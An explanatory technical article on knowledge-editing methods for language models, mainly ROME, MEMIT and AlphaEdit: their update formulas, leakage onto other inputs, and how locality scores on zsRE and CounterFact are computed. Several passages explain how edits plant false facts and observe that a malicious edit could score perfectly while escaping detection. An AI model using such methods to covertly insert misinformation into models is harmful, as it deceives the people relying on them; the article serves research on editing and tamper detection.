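# Locality Scores in Knowledge Editing and the False Beliefs They Miss

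## Facts, edits and false beliefs in a language model

Knowledge editing changes individual facts in a trained language model without retraining it. For example, someone can compute a small change to some of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) that makes it answer that the Louvre is in Rome instead of Paris. Researchers judge an edit by whether the model gives the new answer and whether everything else stayed the same. The second check, called locality or specificity, misses several kinds of false answer, including the one the edit introduced on purpose.

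### How a model comes to answer "Paris"

A language model takes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a GPT model that predicts "Seattle" after the prompt "The Space Needle is located in the city of". To produce longer text, the program picks a token, appends it and runs the model again. Most tests of what a model "knows" use these probabilities or text generated from them.

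The model processes a prompt through a stack of layers. It first turns each token into a vector, its hidden state. Each layer then adds two vectors to the hidden state at each position. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions, and the other comes from the feed-forward block, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. In symbols, h(new) = h(old) + a + m, where a is the attention output and m is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model computes the next-token probabilities from the hidden state of the final token.

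The MLP matters most here because ROME and MEMIT, the two best-known editing methods, change its weights. It multiplies its input by a first matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, passes every entry through a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The output is a weighted sum of vectors stored in the second matrix, with the entries of the long vector as the weights. The MLP can therefore be read as a memory in which the first matrix detects patterns in the input and the second stores the vectors those patterns retrieve. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) conjectured that each "key" in the first matrix captures a pattern in the text and that the matching "value" in the second represents the tokens likely to follow it. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as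 Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents the key-value view as one interpretation among others.

Meng and colleagues hypothesized, more specifically, that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes the last token of the subject's name. Locate-then-edit methods build on this hypothesis. They pick the layers thought to recall a fact and use a formula to change those layers' weights.

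### Triples and edits

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, for example (Louvre, location, Paris). To test whether a model knows it, they put the subject and relation into a sentence template, such as "The Louvre is in the city of", and see how the model completes it. Triples do not always match how a model stores facts, or the facts themselves. Meng and colleagues note that the associations ROME edits run in one direction, so a model stores "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" separately from the same fact stated in reverse, and changing both takes two edits. A triple also has only one object, even when several would be correct. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) cites a test item that asks for Tom Hanks's profession and accepts "actor", although a Google search listed thirteen professions.

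*MQuAKE* (2023) defines an edit as a pair of triples with the same subject and relation but different objects. In the edit (Louvre, location, Paris → Rome), Paris is the old object and Rome is the new one. Hase and colleagues describe editing methods as changing the model's output for a particular prompt from an undesired one to a desired one, which is narrower than this definition suggests. Anything else that should change with the Louvre's location has to follow from that change in output.

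The case for editing rests on cost. *The Life Cycle of Knowledge in Big Language Models* (2023) gives two motives: models pick up a good deal of wrong information in training, and true facts go out of date, as when Britain gets a new prime minister. Retraining would deal with both, but it is out of proportion to a single fact. Fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on the new fact, costs far less and can do a lot of damage. Meng and colleagues tried it on one layer of GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The fine-tuned model rated the new object above the old one in every case. It did the same for subjects that nobody had edited. On questions about similar subjects, the unedited model had rated the true object higher 83% of the time, and after fine-tuning the figure was 10%. Hence the aim, as the survey *Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023) has it, of a precise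 change that leaves irrelevant knowledge alone. (The survey's sample edit changes the president of the USA from Trump to Biden, which a model would by now need reversed.)

Hase and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations turn true outputs into false ones, which is the reverse of the stated purpose. A decent reason for this is that a model is unlikely to have learned in training that the Louvre is in Rome, so if it gives that answer after an edit, the edit is the obvious cause. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) chose the Louvre example for this reason in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models*. The cause was less clear with an older dataset, zsRE, because unedited models often gave its "new" answers high scores already, as Pohl, Ploner and Akbik (2025) point out in *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*.

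Research on correcting language models consists largely of experiments that put false facts into them. Success at this is weak evidence that a method can correct errors, and Hase and colleagues cite earlier evidence that inserting falsehoods is easier. But the experiments are useful evidence for anyone worried about tampering. Meng and colleagues warned that others could use direct editing to add malicious misinformation to a model.

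### The three standard scores

Nearly every paper in the field reports the same three criteria, under varying names. For the Louvre edit they look like this:

| Criterion | Other names | A test question | A pass |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficacy | reliability | The Louvre is in the city of … | Rome |
| Generalization | generality, paraphrase score | Where would a visitor go to see the Louvre? | Rome |
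| Locality | specificity | Notre-Dame is in the city of … | Paris |

Each score is an average over many edits. *Massive Editing for Large Language Models Based on Dynamic Weight Generation* (2025) defines efficacy and generalization as the share of questions on which the edited model's most probable answer is the requested one, and locality as the share of irrelevant questions on which the edited and unedited models agree. On CounterFact, the dataset that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, an edit instead succeeds if "Rome" is more probable than "Paris", even if another word is more probable than both.

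The criteria have barely changed since. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) illustrates the first two with the president of Mexico. An edited model should name Claudia Sheinbaum both when asked who the president is and when asked who currently leads the country.

Generalization and locality tend to trade off against each other. If locality is measured as agreement with the unedited model, an editor that did nothing would score perfectly, so a locality score is almost meaningless without a generalization score. *ALOE* (2026), which introduces an editor of the same name, reports locality of 0.981 to 1.000 across its nine combinations of model and benchmark, but generalization of only 0.217 to 0.472. In the same tests, ROME generalizes to reworded questions on Qwen3-8B, but its locality is no higher than 0.20. Long runs of edits make the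 problem worse. The method in *KLOD* (2026) had the best locality of the editors compared there, but scored only 44.75 out of 100 after 3,000 successive CounterFact edits to Llama 3 8B.

### In what sense a model believes something

An edited model that keeps answering "Rome" believes that the Louvre is in Rome, at least by an undemanding standard of belief. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) adopts a behavioral standard of this kind from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, under which a model believes something if it consistently says so, or says things that agree with it, when asked directly. High efficacy and high generalization nearly guarantee that an edited model meets this standard.

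Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, use stricter tests to measure how deeply a model believes a planted falsehood. One falsehood was that cakes bake at 450°F, when the usual figure is 350°F. They had the model write code for a smart oven to see whether it would use the wrong temperature without being asked about it. In another test, they told the model that its fine-tuning had contained something false and that it should answer from common sense and first principles. They also checked whether the model's internal activations for the planted claim resembled those for true statements.

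The behavioral part of this gives a working definition of belief. A model believes a fact if it states the fact across different wordings, uses it in reasoning, and maintains it when challenged. This definition is operational and leaves open whether the model is a subject that holds beliefs.

Philosophers and computer scientists dispute even a modest use of the word "belief" for language models. *Are language models rational?* (2024) gives the easiest argument for using it: models know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief, so models have beliefs. It also raises the difficulty that many internal states represent something without being beliefs. A belief is defective if it is false, and one would have to show that this standard applies to a model's states.

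Hase and colleagues describe two rival pictures of a language model. It may simulate the many people whose text it learned from, so it is unclear whose belief an edit has changed. Or it may be more like a database, in which case the people who built it are to blame for any contradictions. When an edit fails a test because it doesn't carry over to a new context, the cause could therefore be a bad editing method or a model that never had one consistent view.

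Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, addressed part of this dispute experimentally. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting social science experiments. For each case, they asked each model sixteen questions about the same unknown, some calling for a probability and others for a decision. They then tested whether a single number per case, inferred from some of the answers, predicted the rest. It did for highly capable models, with a concordance of 0.8 to 0.95 (0.5 is chance), but it worked much less well for weak models. Smolin and Wilder grant that a skeptic could accept all of these results and still deny that they are evidence of belief.

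The trend across models is awkward for knowledge editing because much of the editing literature relies on GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, which are older and weaker than any model in that comparison. Claims about their "beliefs" are therefore shakier than the same claims about a current system, and are safest read as shorthand for patterns of answers.

### Inserted falsehoods, collateral falsehoods and inconsistencies

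An edit can cause more than one kind of error in a model. The most obvious is the inserted falsehood, which is the false claim the edit was meant to add, such as "the Louvre is in Rome."

A collateral falsehood is a false answer that an edit causes on a matter it was not meant to change. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium to say that the Louvre is in Rome, and found that once a prompt mentioned the Louvre, the model would also complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL to say that Pierre Curie worked in medicine, then asked about another physicist, Robert Millikan. After edits with two of the rival methods, the model said that Millikan worked in medicine too, which is a collateral falsehood. After the ROME edit, it said that he worked in astronomy. That is also wrong, but the edit did not cause the error, because the unedited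 model had already called him an astronomer.

An edited model can also be inconsistent, stating the new fact but denying, or failing to infer, what follows from it. For example, it might say that the Louvre is in Rome and that the Seine runs past it. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) gives its human raters an example of a self-contradictory passage, in which the Eiffel Tower was built in Rome in 1887 under the supervision of, among others, Giovanni Battista Piranesi, who died in 1778.

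However, it is often hard to say what should follow from an edit. Hase and colleagues ask where the prime minister would live if it were no longer at 10 Downing Street. There are several possible answers and little reason to prefer one over the others.

Some answers are hard to classify. Suppose that after the Louvre edit the model also places the *Mona Lisa* in Rome. The answer is false, and the edit caused it. It also follows from the edited claim that the Louvre is in Rome. A researcher testing whether the edit worked would welcome it as a sign of success, but someone who relies on the model for facts now gets two wrong answers instead of one.

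Under the standard scores, an inserted falsehood counts as a success for efficacy. Locality doesn't measure it, because the locality test questions cover only facts other than the edited one. This is reasonable for an honest editor, who chose the new fact, wants it in the model, and worries about damage elsewhere.

The same scores are useless to someone who has received a model from a stranger and wants to know whether anyone has tampered with it, because the tests are built around known edits and this person has no list of them. Even with a list, a malicious edit could score 100 on all three criteria and so count as flawless. Such an edit would be especially hard to notice because the model would still give its usual answers to questions about neighboring facts.

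### The models behind the numbers

Most experiments in this field use small open models, so their figures do not describe frontier systems. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), and Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues used models from 355 million to 6 billion parameters. Researchers keep using small models partly out of habit. Pohl and colleagues stayed with GPT-J and GPT-2 XL in 2025 because the related literature used them and because MEMIT's developers had published settings only for those two. *EvoEdit* (2025) adds Llama 3 8B to the same pair, and the 2026 papers on *ALOE* and *KLOD* use models of about that size. Slocum and colleagues, by contrast, ran most of their experiments on Llama 3.3 70B.

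There is also no simple way to correct for model size. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) found a wider gap in smaller models between accepting a planted fact and reasoning correctly from it, which suggests that results from GPT-2 XL overstate how inconsistent a larger model would be after an edit. But that comparison covers only a few models, none near the frontier. It also concerns reasoning, so it is not evidence that a larger model would have fewer collateral falsehoods.

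## How ROME and MEMIT write a fact into the weights

ROME, short for Rank-One Model Editing, changes one matrix in one layer of the model. For the Louvre edit, it computes the output that layer would need at the word "Louvre" for the model to answer "Rome", then alters the matrix so that the layer produces that output. The model processes all other text through the same matrix, so the edit also changes the layer's output for other inputs, by an amount that a short formula gives.

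### Causal tracing

Meng and colleagues looked for a suitable layer with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally while they record every hidden state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens. This removes most of the information about which building the prompt names, so the probability of "Seattle" drops. The restored run uses the same noisy input but resets one hidden state to its value from the clean run. If this brings back much of the probability of "Seattle", that state carried information about the fact. The indirect effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the restored run minus its probability in the corrupted run.

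They traced 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right. The noise cut the average probability of the correct answer from 27.0% to about 8.5%. Restoring states at the end of the prompt in the last layers helped, which is no surprise, since the model reads its prediction from there. States in the middle layers at the last token of the subject's name also had a strong effect, and this was new. Restoring just one of them, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 percentage points on average. (An appendix has the probability rising to 15.0%, which would make the gain about 6.5 points.)

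Meng and colleagues then tried to separate the effect of the MLPs from that of attention. Restoring the output of a single MLP did almost nothing, so they restored ten neighboring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They also restored a hidden state in a low layer while holding the MLPs at that token to their corrupted outputs. The restored state then lost its effect, which suggests it had worked through the MLPs above it. Holding attention to its corrupted outputs made no comparable difference.

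From these results, they hypothesized that middle-layer MLPs recall facts at the subject's last token and that attention in later layers then copies the result to the end of the prompt. This describes the average fact, but some facts don't fit. For example, when GPT-2 XL recalls where Mitsubishi Electric has its headquarters, the decisive token is "Mitsubishi", although "Electric" comes last.

### The key and the value

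ROME edits the second matrix of one MLP, written W here. It applies the key-value view to W alone, so the key k is the MLP's long intermediate vector, the value v is the MLP's output, and multiplying W by k gives approximately v. To store (Louvre, location, Rome), ROME needs a key that represents the Louvre and a value that makes the model output "Rome".

To compute the key, k*, the program runs the model on short random texts that each end in "Louvre", records the intermediate vector at the last token of the name, and averages the results. It varies the texts because the vector depends somewhat on the words before the name. The main text of the paper describes 50 random prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens, while the appendix describes 20 prefixes of 5 or 10 tokens. The program doesn't use the Louvre's location to compute k*.

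The value, v*, comes from a search. With all weights frozen, the program replaces the MLP's output at the last subject token with a trial vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent for at most 20 steps to reduce

loss(z) = −log Prob("Rome" after "The Louvre is in the city of") + drift(z).

The first term, averaged over random prefixes, is small when the model gives the new object. The second term measures how much the change alters the model's predictions after "The Louvre is a". It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

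The second term is meant to limit what Meng and colleagues call essence drift, in which the subject turns into a different kind of thing. When they used constrained fine-tuning to teach a model that Liberty Island is in Scotland, the model then described the island as a university campus. ROME's penalty does not always prevent this. After a ROME edit that made Microsoft the developer of the video game *Sonic Drift 2*, GPT-2 XL wrote that Microsoft had used the game for years as a standard for Microsoft Office. Meng and colleagues say such drift is hard to detect quantitatively and easier to notice by reading the output.

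The loss uses only two kinds of prompt, the one for the edited fact and the "is a" prompt, so it doesn't directly constrain the model's answers about when the Louvre opened or who designed its pyramid.

### The rank-one update

ROME now needs a new matrix Ŵ that sends k* exactly to v* and disturbs the existing pairs as little as possible. Put the existing keys side by side as the columns of a matrix K, and their values as the columns of V. The problem is then to

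minimize ‖ŴK − V‖² subject to Ŵk* = v*.

The derivation assumes that training left W as the best least-squares fit to the existing pairs, so that WC = VKᵀ, where C = KKᵀ. Adding the constraint, with a vector Λ of Lagrange multipliers (the usual device for minimizing under a constraint), gives ŴC = VKᵀ + Λ(k*)ᵀ. Subtracting the first equation from the second leaves (Ŵ − W)C = Λ(k*)ᵀ, and therefore

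Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / (k* · C⁻¹k*).

The dot stands for the dot product of two vectors. The change to W is a column vector times a row vector. This product is a matrix of rank one, which gives the method its name. The row determines how strongly an input triggers the change, and the column determines what the change adds to the output.

Nobody has a list of all the keys in a model, but the formula needs only C, up to a constant factor. Meng and colleagues estimated C from 100,000 key vectors that they collected as the model processed Wikipedia articles, using every kind of token and not just names. An edit to GPT-2 XL at layer 18 took about two seconds.

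### Leakage onto other keys

On any other text, the MLP receives some other key k, and its output changes from Wk to Ŵk. Substituting the formula for Ŵ gives the size of the change:

Ŵk − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × a(k), with a(k) = (k* · C⁻¹k) / (k* · C⁻¹k*).

The edit changes the output at its target key k* by the vector v* − Wk*. It changes the output at any key k by a(k) times that vector, and a(k) is the leakage. At k* itself, a(k) is 1. It is zero only when k* · C⁻¹k is zero, so the edit changes the output at almost every other key. a(k) can also be negative, and then the edit pushes the output in the opposite direction.

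The following example uses made-up keys with two entries, while real keys have thousands. Let C be the identity matrix and let the Louvre's key be k* = (1, 0), so that a(k) is the first entry of k. A different subject with key (0.1, 0.99) receives 10% of the change, and the Louvre in another sentence, with key (0.95, 0.31), receives 95%.

C matters when keys overlap, because multiplying by C⁻¹ reduces the weight of components that many keys share. Suppose k* = (1, 1), where the first entry is active for nearly every token and the second only for the Louvre, and an unrelated subject has key (1, 0). If C is the identity, the unrelated subject receives 50% of the change. If C is instead diagonal with entries 100 and 1, because the first entry is so active across Wikipedia, the share falls to 0.01/1.01, or about 1%.

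It may not discount enough of what names in particular share. In *SUIT* (2025), Park, Kim and Jo argue that subjects' keys contain general components, such as one for being a proper noun, which can carry an edit over to unrelated subjects. Their method computes keys for 10,000 subjects, finds the strongest directions those keys share, and removes those directions from k* before the edit.

Real models are messier than the toy case. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) compared the keys of edited facts with keys from altered versions of the same text, using a similarity score that adjusts for the overall spread of keys. Rephrasing the text or shuffling its words lowered the score from 1.0 to below 0.4, sometimes to the level of a random key. Adding a long context left it anywhere between 0.2 and 0.9. The toy figure of 95% is therefore somewhat high, and an edit can fail to apply to its own subject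 when the wording changes. Some unrelated keys were also very similar, such as those for Michael Jordan and those from a text about Kobe.

### An edit keyed to the subject

The relation affects a ROME edit only through v*. The key, which determines which inputs the edit affects, depends only on the subject.

In a GPT-style model, each token's representation depends only on that token and the ones before it. The prompts "The Louvre is in the city of" and "The Louvre opened to the public in" are identical through the word "Louvre", so the edited MLP receives the same key at that word in both. The edit therefore makes the same change to the MLP's output there, whether the rest of the prompt is about the museum's location or its history.

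The second answer may still be correct, because attention in the later layers picks out different information for different questions and may ignore what the edit added about Rome. Leakage changes a hidden state, but it produces a collateral falsehood only if it also changes an answer. The largest changes occur when a prompt names the Louvre, whatever the prompt then asks. These changes also remain available to later tokens, which fits Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues' finding that mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model place Obama's birthplace in Rome.

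Neighborhood prompts leave out the edited subject. They are about Notre-Dame, whose key typically overlaps much less with the Louvre's. Meng and colleagues chose these neighbors as the other subjects most likely to be affected, because they expected the model to represent them similarly. The neighbors are therefore hard cases among other subjects, but leakage is usually smallest when the prompt is about another subject.

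*Everything is Editable* (2024) gives an idea of how much the method depends on the subject's position. In its experiments, moving the edit from the last token of the subject to the last token of the question lowered accuracy on the edited questions from 77.9% to 44.1% for ROME and from 74.8% to 37.6% for MEMIT.

### MEMIT and the weight on old keys

ROME stores one fact at a time. Running it repeatedly stores more facts, but each new edit also changes the layer's output for the keys of earlier edits. *Knowledge in Superposition* (2024) extends ROME's formula to a sequence of edits and finds that this interference vanishes only if the model's representations of different facts are perfectly orthogonal (at right angles to one another).

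Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, introduced MEMIT to store thousands of facts at once. It gives up the requirement that each new key go exactly to its new value. Write K₀ and M₀ for the old keys and values, and K₁ and M₁ for the new ones. MEMIT looks for the matrix Ŵ that minimizes

‖ŴK₀ − M₀‖² + ‖ŴK₁ − M₁‖²,

which trades errors on the old facts against errors on the new ones. The solution is to add to W the matrix

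Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹.

Here R = M₁ − WK₁ is the gap between the new values and what the old weights produce. C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of keys, again taken from Wikipedia text. Raising λ makes the old keys count more, which preserves more of the original behavior and weakens the edits. Meng and colleagues used 15,000 for GPT-J and 20,000 for the larger GPT-NeoX, while *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) used 4,000 for a LLaMA model.

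The case of a single fact in a single layer shows why the two go together. Let q = k* · S⁻¹k*, where S is the average of kkᵀ. The formula for Δ then reduces to

Δk = (v* − Wk*) × a(k) × q / (q + λ),

where a(k) is the same leakage share as in ROME. The last factor does not depend on k. A larger λ therefore shrinks the change on other keys, but it shrinks the change on the edited key in exactly the same proportion. With the made-up value q = 5,000 and λ = 15,000, a quarter of the intended change lands on the target, and a key with 10% leakage receives 2.5%. The ratio between them is still ten to one. With thousands of facts in a batch, the new keys interact and the arithmetic is no longer this simple.

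MEMIT edits several layers to make up for weak updates in any one of them. For GPT-J, these are layers 3 to 8, which Meng and colleagues chose using causal tracing. MEMIT first searches for a hidden state z that would make the model give the new object if it were placed at layer 8 at the subject's last token. It then edits the layers in order, starting with layer 3, whose update aims to cover a sixth of the distance to z. The update to layer 4 aims to cover a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, which aims to cover the rest. After each edit, MEMIT recomputes the hidden states because every later layer now receives different input. The search for z printed in the MEMIT paper has no term against essence drift, but *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* lists a KL weight of 0.0625 among the settings it took from the original.

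MEMIT's keys, like ROME's, come from the subject's name alone. If a batch contains two edits about one subject, such as the Louvre's location and its architect, both have the same key, apart from randomness in the prefixes, but need different values. No matrix can map one key to two values, so the least-squares solution is a compromise between them. MEMIT rejects batches with conflicting requests, but it treats two requests as conflicting only if they share both subject and relation.

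*Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) observes that researchers typically edit one relation of a subject and then move on to a new subject, so they risk overlooking damage to related facts. This damage is easy to miss with CounterFact, the usual dataset, because most of its subjects appear only once (its 21,919 records cover 20,391 different subjects).

*Relation Also Knows* (2024) scored MEMIT separately for specificity across subjects and specificity across relations, using 1,000 single edits to GPT-2 XL. After editing, the subject score fell only from 78.7 to 77.4, while the relation score fell from 100 to 61.3. The paper attributes this to MEMIT relying only on the model's knowledge of the subject, as one would expect from the formula for the key.

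### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT balances damage to old facts against success with new ones. *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) instead allows only changes Δ that have no effect on old keys, meaning that ΔK₀ = 0. Such changes lie in the (left) null space of K₀.

To find such changes, the program collects keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computes the matrix K₀K₀ᵀ. The eigenvectors of this matrix are directions in the space of keys, and each eigenvalue measures how much the sampled keys use that direction. The program keeps the unused directions, those with eigenvalue zero, and builds from them a matrix P that strips everything else out of a vector. Any change of the form ΔP then leaves the old outputs alone, because (W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀. What remains is to fit the new facts without making the change too large:

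minimize ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖².

Here V₁ holds the new values. For edits made in sequence, a third term protects the keys of earlier edits. P depends only on the model, so the program computes it once and reuses it. Fang and colleagues say the projection adds a single line of code to MEMIT.

The proof that old outputs stay the same applies only to the sampled keys, and only if the directions used for the edit have an eigenvalue of exactly zero. Eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so Fang and colleagues treat every eigenvalue up to 0.01 as zero, which allows small changes in the outputs even for facts in the sample. With a strict zero, there would usually be few or no directions left in which to make an edit.

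Keys outside the sample have no guarantee. For a single edit, AlphaEdit's solution gives a leakage share of the same form as ROME's, with P in place of C⁻¹:

a(k) = (k* · Pk) / (k* · Pk*).

With AlphaEdit, an unrelated key that overlaps with k* only in heavily used directions receives none of the change. But a key for the Louvre in another sentence probably overlaps with k* in the rarely used directions too, so it still receives much of the change, as it must for the edit to survive rewording. AlphaEdit thus protects other subjects better than MEMIT does, but it has no mechanism for protecting other facts about the edited subject. Park and colleagues make a related criticism, that AlphaEdit constrains the change to the matrix but adds no constraint on how k* and v* are computed.

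The protection is partial even for other subjects. When Fang and colleagues made 2,000 successive CounterFact edits to LLaMA 3 8B, specificity fell from 89.48 to 67.88. With MEMIT, it fell to 51.56.

### Does tracing find the right layer?

The design of ROME and MEMIT assumes that finding where a model stores a fact tells you where to edit it. Meng and colleagues had some evidence for this because, on average, ROME generalized best in the middle layers, where tracing effects were also strongest. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether the assumption holds for individual facts. If it does, editing a layer should work especially well when the fact's trace is strong there.

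They took 652 facts that GPT-J knows and applied ROME at nine different layers. For each edit, they measured how far the probability of the new object rose, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. The correlation between this score and the tracing effect was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

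Many of the facts had their strongest traces outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, for example in layers 16 to 20, but the edits still worked. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer except the last.

Hase and colleagues then changed the editing task to see whether a connection between tracing and editing success would appear. They erased facts, amplified them, and made the model recover a fact after noise was added to its subject, a task that closely mimics causal tracing. Across these tasks and four editing methods, tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation in editing success. This is strong evidence within the range tested, which covered only short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters.

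Part of the case for tracing still holds. Tracing drew attention to the last subject token, and ROME does work better there on average than at other tokens. The choice of layer also matters a great deal, but tracing a fact to layer 17 doesn't justify editing that layer.

Hase and colleagues suggest that information about a subject accumulates over many layers, so an edit to one layer can override what the others contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But they also point out that swapping a model's layers around badly damages it, so the point at which information enters should matter. If information does accumulate in this way, a high efficacy score is weak evidence that the old fact is gone. ROME changes only one layer's weights, and whatever the other layers contributed toward "Paris" may still be there, outweighed by the edit.

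## The neighborhood test behind the standard locality score

An edit changes a layer's output for almost every input, but a locality test covers only a few of them. The score therefore depends on which questions the test's designers chose and what they counted as a pass. Most published locality scores come from two datasets, zsRE and CounterFact, and the same editor can score very differently on each.

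### zsRE and its one unrelated question

zsRE (Zero-Shot Relation Extraction) began as a question-answering dataset, and researchers later adapted it for editing. Each record has a question about the fact to edit, a rewording of that question, and one unrelated question drawn at random from the rest of the dataset. Meng and colleagues print a sample record. The edit makes the model give 1958 as the year in which the Panzer 58, a tank, went into commission, which is true. The locality question asks when the Wave Hill walk-off, an Australian strike, ended.

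Locality on zsRE is the share of unrelated questions that the edited model gets right. Meng and colleagues ran seven editors on 10,000 records with GPT-2 XL. The unedited model scored 24.2, and the edited models scored between 23.2 and 24.9. Meng and colleagues concluded that the score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage". The unrelated questions come from a huge space of possible facts, while an edit is most likely to damage facts about related subjects.

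The model's low accuracy before editing makes this worse. Where the model was already wrong, an edit can replace one wrong answer with another without changing the score. The baseline is 24.2, so this can happen on about three quarters of the test.

The score does fall when the damage is severe enough. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HiEdit*, made 8,000 zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another. With ROME, accuracy on the unrelated questions fell from 38.64 to 0.66. With their own editor, it rose to 48.42. One plausible reason is that the edits are themselves short answers to zsRE questions, so the model gets better at the format. But the rise still means the edits changed the model's answers to unrelated questions, so the score isn't measuring whether everything else stayed the same.

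### One CounterFact record from edit to result

Meng and colleagues meant CounterFact to be harder, so the edit in each of its 21,919 records introduces a false fact. They took true triples from ParaRel, a collection with hand-written sentence templates for each relation. They replaced each triple's object with another that fits the same relation, such as one city with another city. The dataset's published totals imply about 34 relations, so the records cover few kinds of fact.

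Record 1067 concerns Gazi University, which has its headquarters in Ankara. The edit changes the location to Glasgow, using the prompt "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". Two paraphrase prompts, including "Gazi University is headquartered in", test whether the edit generalizes.

To build the neighborhood prompts, Meng and colleagues searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for other subjects with the same relation and the same old object. For record 1067, these are other organizations with headquarters in Ankara. They inserted the names into the relation's templates and sampled ten of the resulting prompts. The ten prompts are about the broadcasters TRT Haber and TRT Avaz, the airline AnadoluJet, the National Intelligence Organization, the Turkish Red Crescent, the Turkish Historical Society, two football clubs, and Agricultural Bank, which appears twice in different wordings.

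An editor that had taught the model to say "Glasgow" after any mention of headquarters would fail most of these prompts.

To score the record, a program edits the model and runs it on each of the ten prompts. It reads off two probabilities, one for "Ankara" and one for "Glasgow", and the model passes a prompt if "Ankara" is more probable. The following made-up figures show how this works for three of the prompts:

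| Prompt about | Ankara | Glasgow | Istanbul | Result | Ankara minus Glasgow |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turkish Red Crescent | 12% | 0% | 5% | pass | +12 |
| AnadoluJet | 3% | 2% | 30% | pass | +1 |
| TRT Avaz | 2% | 9% | 4% | fail | −7 |

The program doesn't use the Istanbul column. The model passes on AnadoluJet even though it would answer "Istanbul" if someone asked.

Old and new objects can differ in their number of tokens. Wang and colleagues point out that the usual CounterFact metrics drop the surplus tokens to make the lengths match, and warn that this can make the results inaccurate when the name is long.

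### Neighborhood score, magnitude and the combined score

Here o is the old object and o* is the new one. The neighborhood score (NS) is the percentage of neighborhood prompts on which P(o) > P(o*) after the edit. The neighborhood magnitude (NM) is the average of P(o) − P(o*), in percentage points. In the made-up example, NS is 67 because the model passes two prompts out of three, and NM is (12 + 1 − 7)/3 = 2.

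The efficacy score (ES) and the paraphrase score (PS) use the opposite comparison, P(o*) > P(o), on the edited prompt and its rewordings. Meng and colleagues combine all three in a harmonic mean:

S = 3 / (1/ES + 1/PS + 1/NS).

For ROME on GPT-2 XL, the three scores are 100.0, 96.4 and 75.4. Their reciprocals are 0.01000, 0.01037 and 0.01326, which add up to 0.03364. Dividing 3 by this sum gives the published harmonic mean of 89.2.

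A harmonic mean stays low if any of its parts is low. Plain fine-tuning on GPT-J failed nearly 90% of the neighborhood prompts, and its three scores were 100.0, 96.6 and 10.3. Their ordinary average is 69.0, but their harmonic mean is 25.5.

Some editors had lower combined scores than the unedited model. Unedited GPT-2 XL scores 30.5, because it already prefers the false object in 22.2% of cases and does well on the neighborhood prompts. Meng and colleagues also trained versions of two rival editors, KE and MEND, on CounterFact. Both use a separate network to predict the weight change. Their efficacy scores were 99.9 and 100.0, but their neighborhood scores were 6.9 and 5.5, so their combined scores were 18.1 and 14.9.

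### ROME's results in 2022

The CounterFact figures below come from 7,500 records on GPT-2 XL. The zsRE column gives the same editors' results on the older test. KE and MEND are the standard versions. Constrained fine-tuning limits how far each weight may move.

| Editor | zsRE locality | ES | PS | NS | NM | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24.2 | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 | 5.0 | 30.5 |
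| Fine-tuning | 23.2 | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 | −6.2 | 65.1 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 23.4 | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 | 3.5 | 66.9 |
| KE | 24.9 | 84.3 | 75.4 | 30.9 | −11.0 | 52.2 |
| MEND | 24.1 | 99.1 | 65.4 | 37.9 | −11.6 | 57.9 |
| ROME | 24.2 | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 89.2 |

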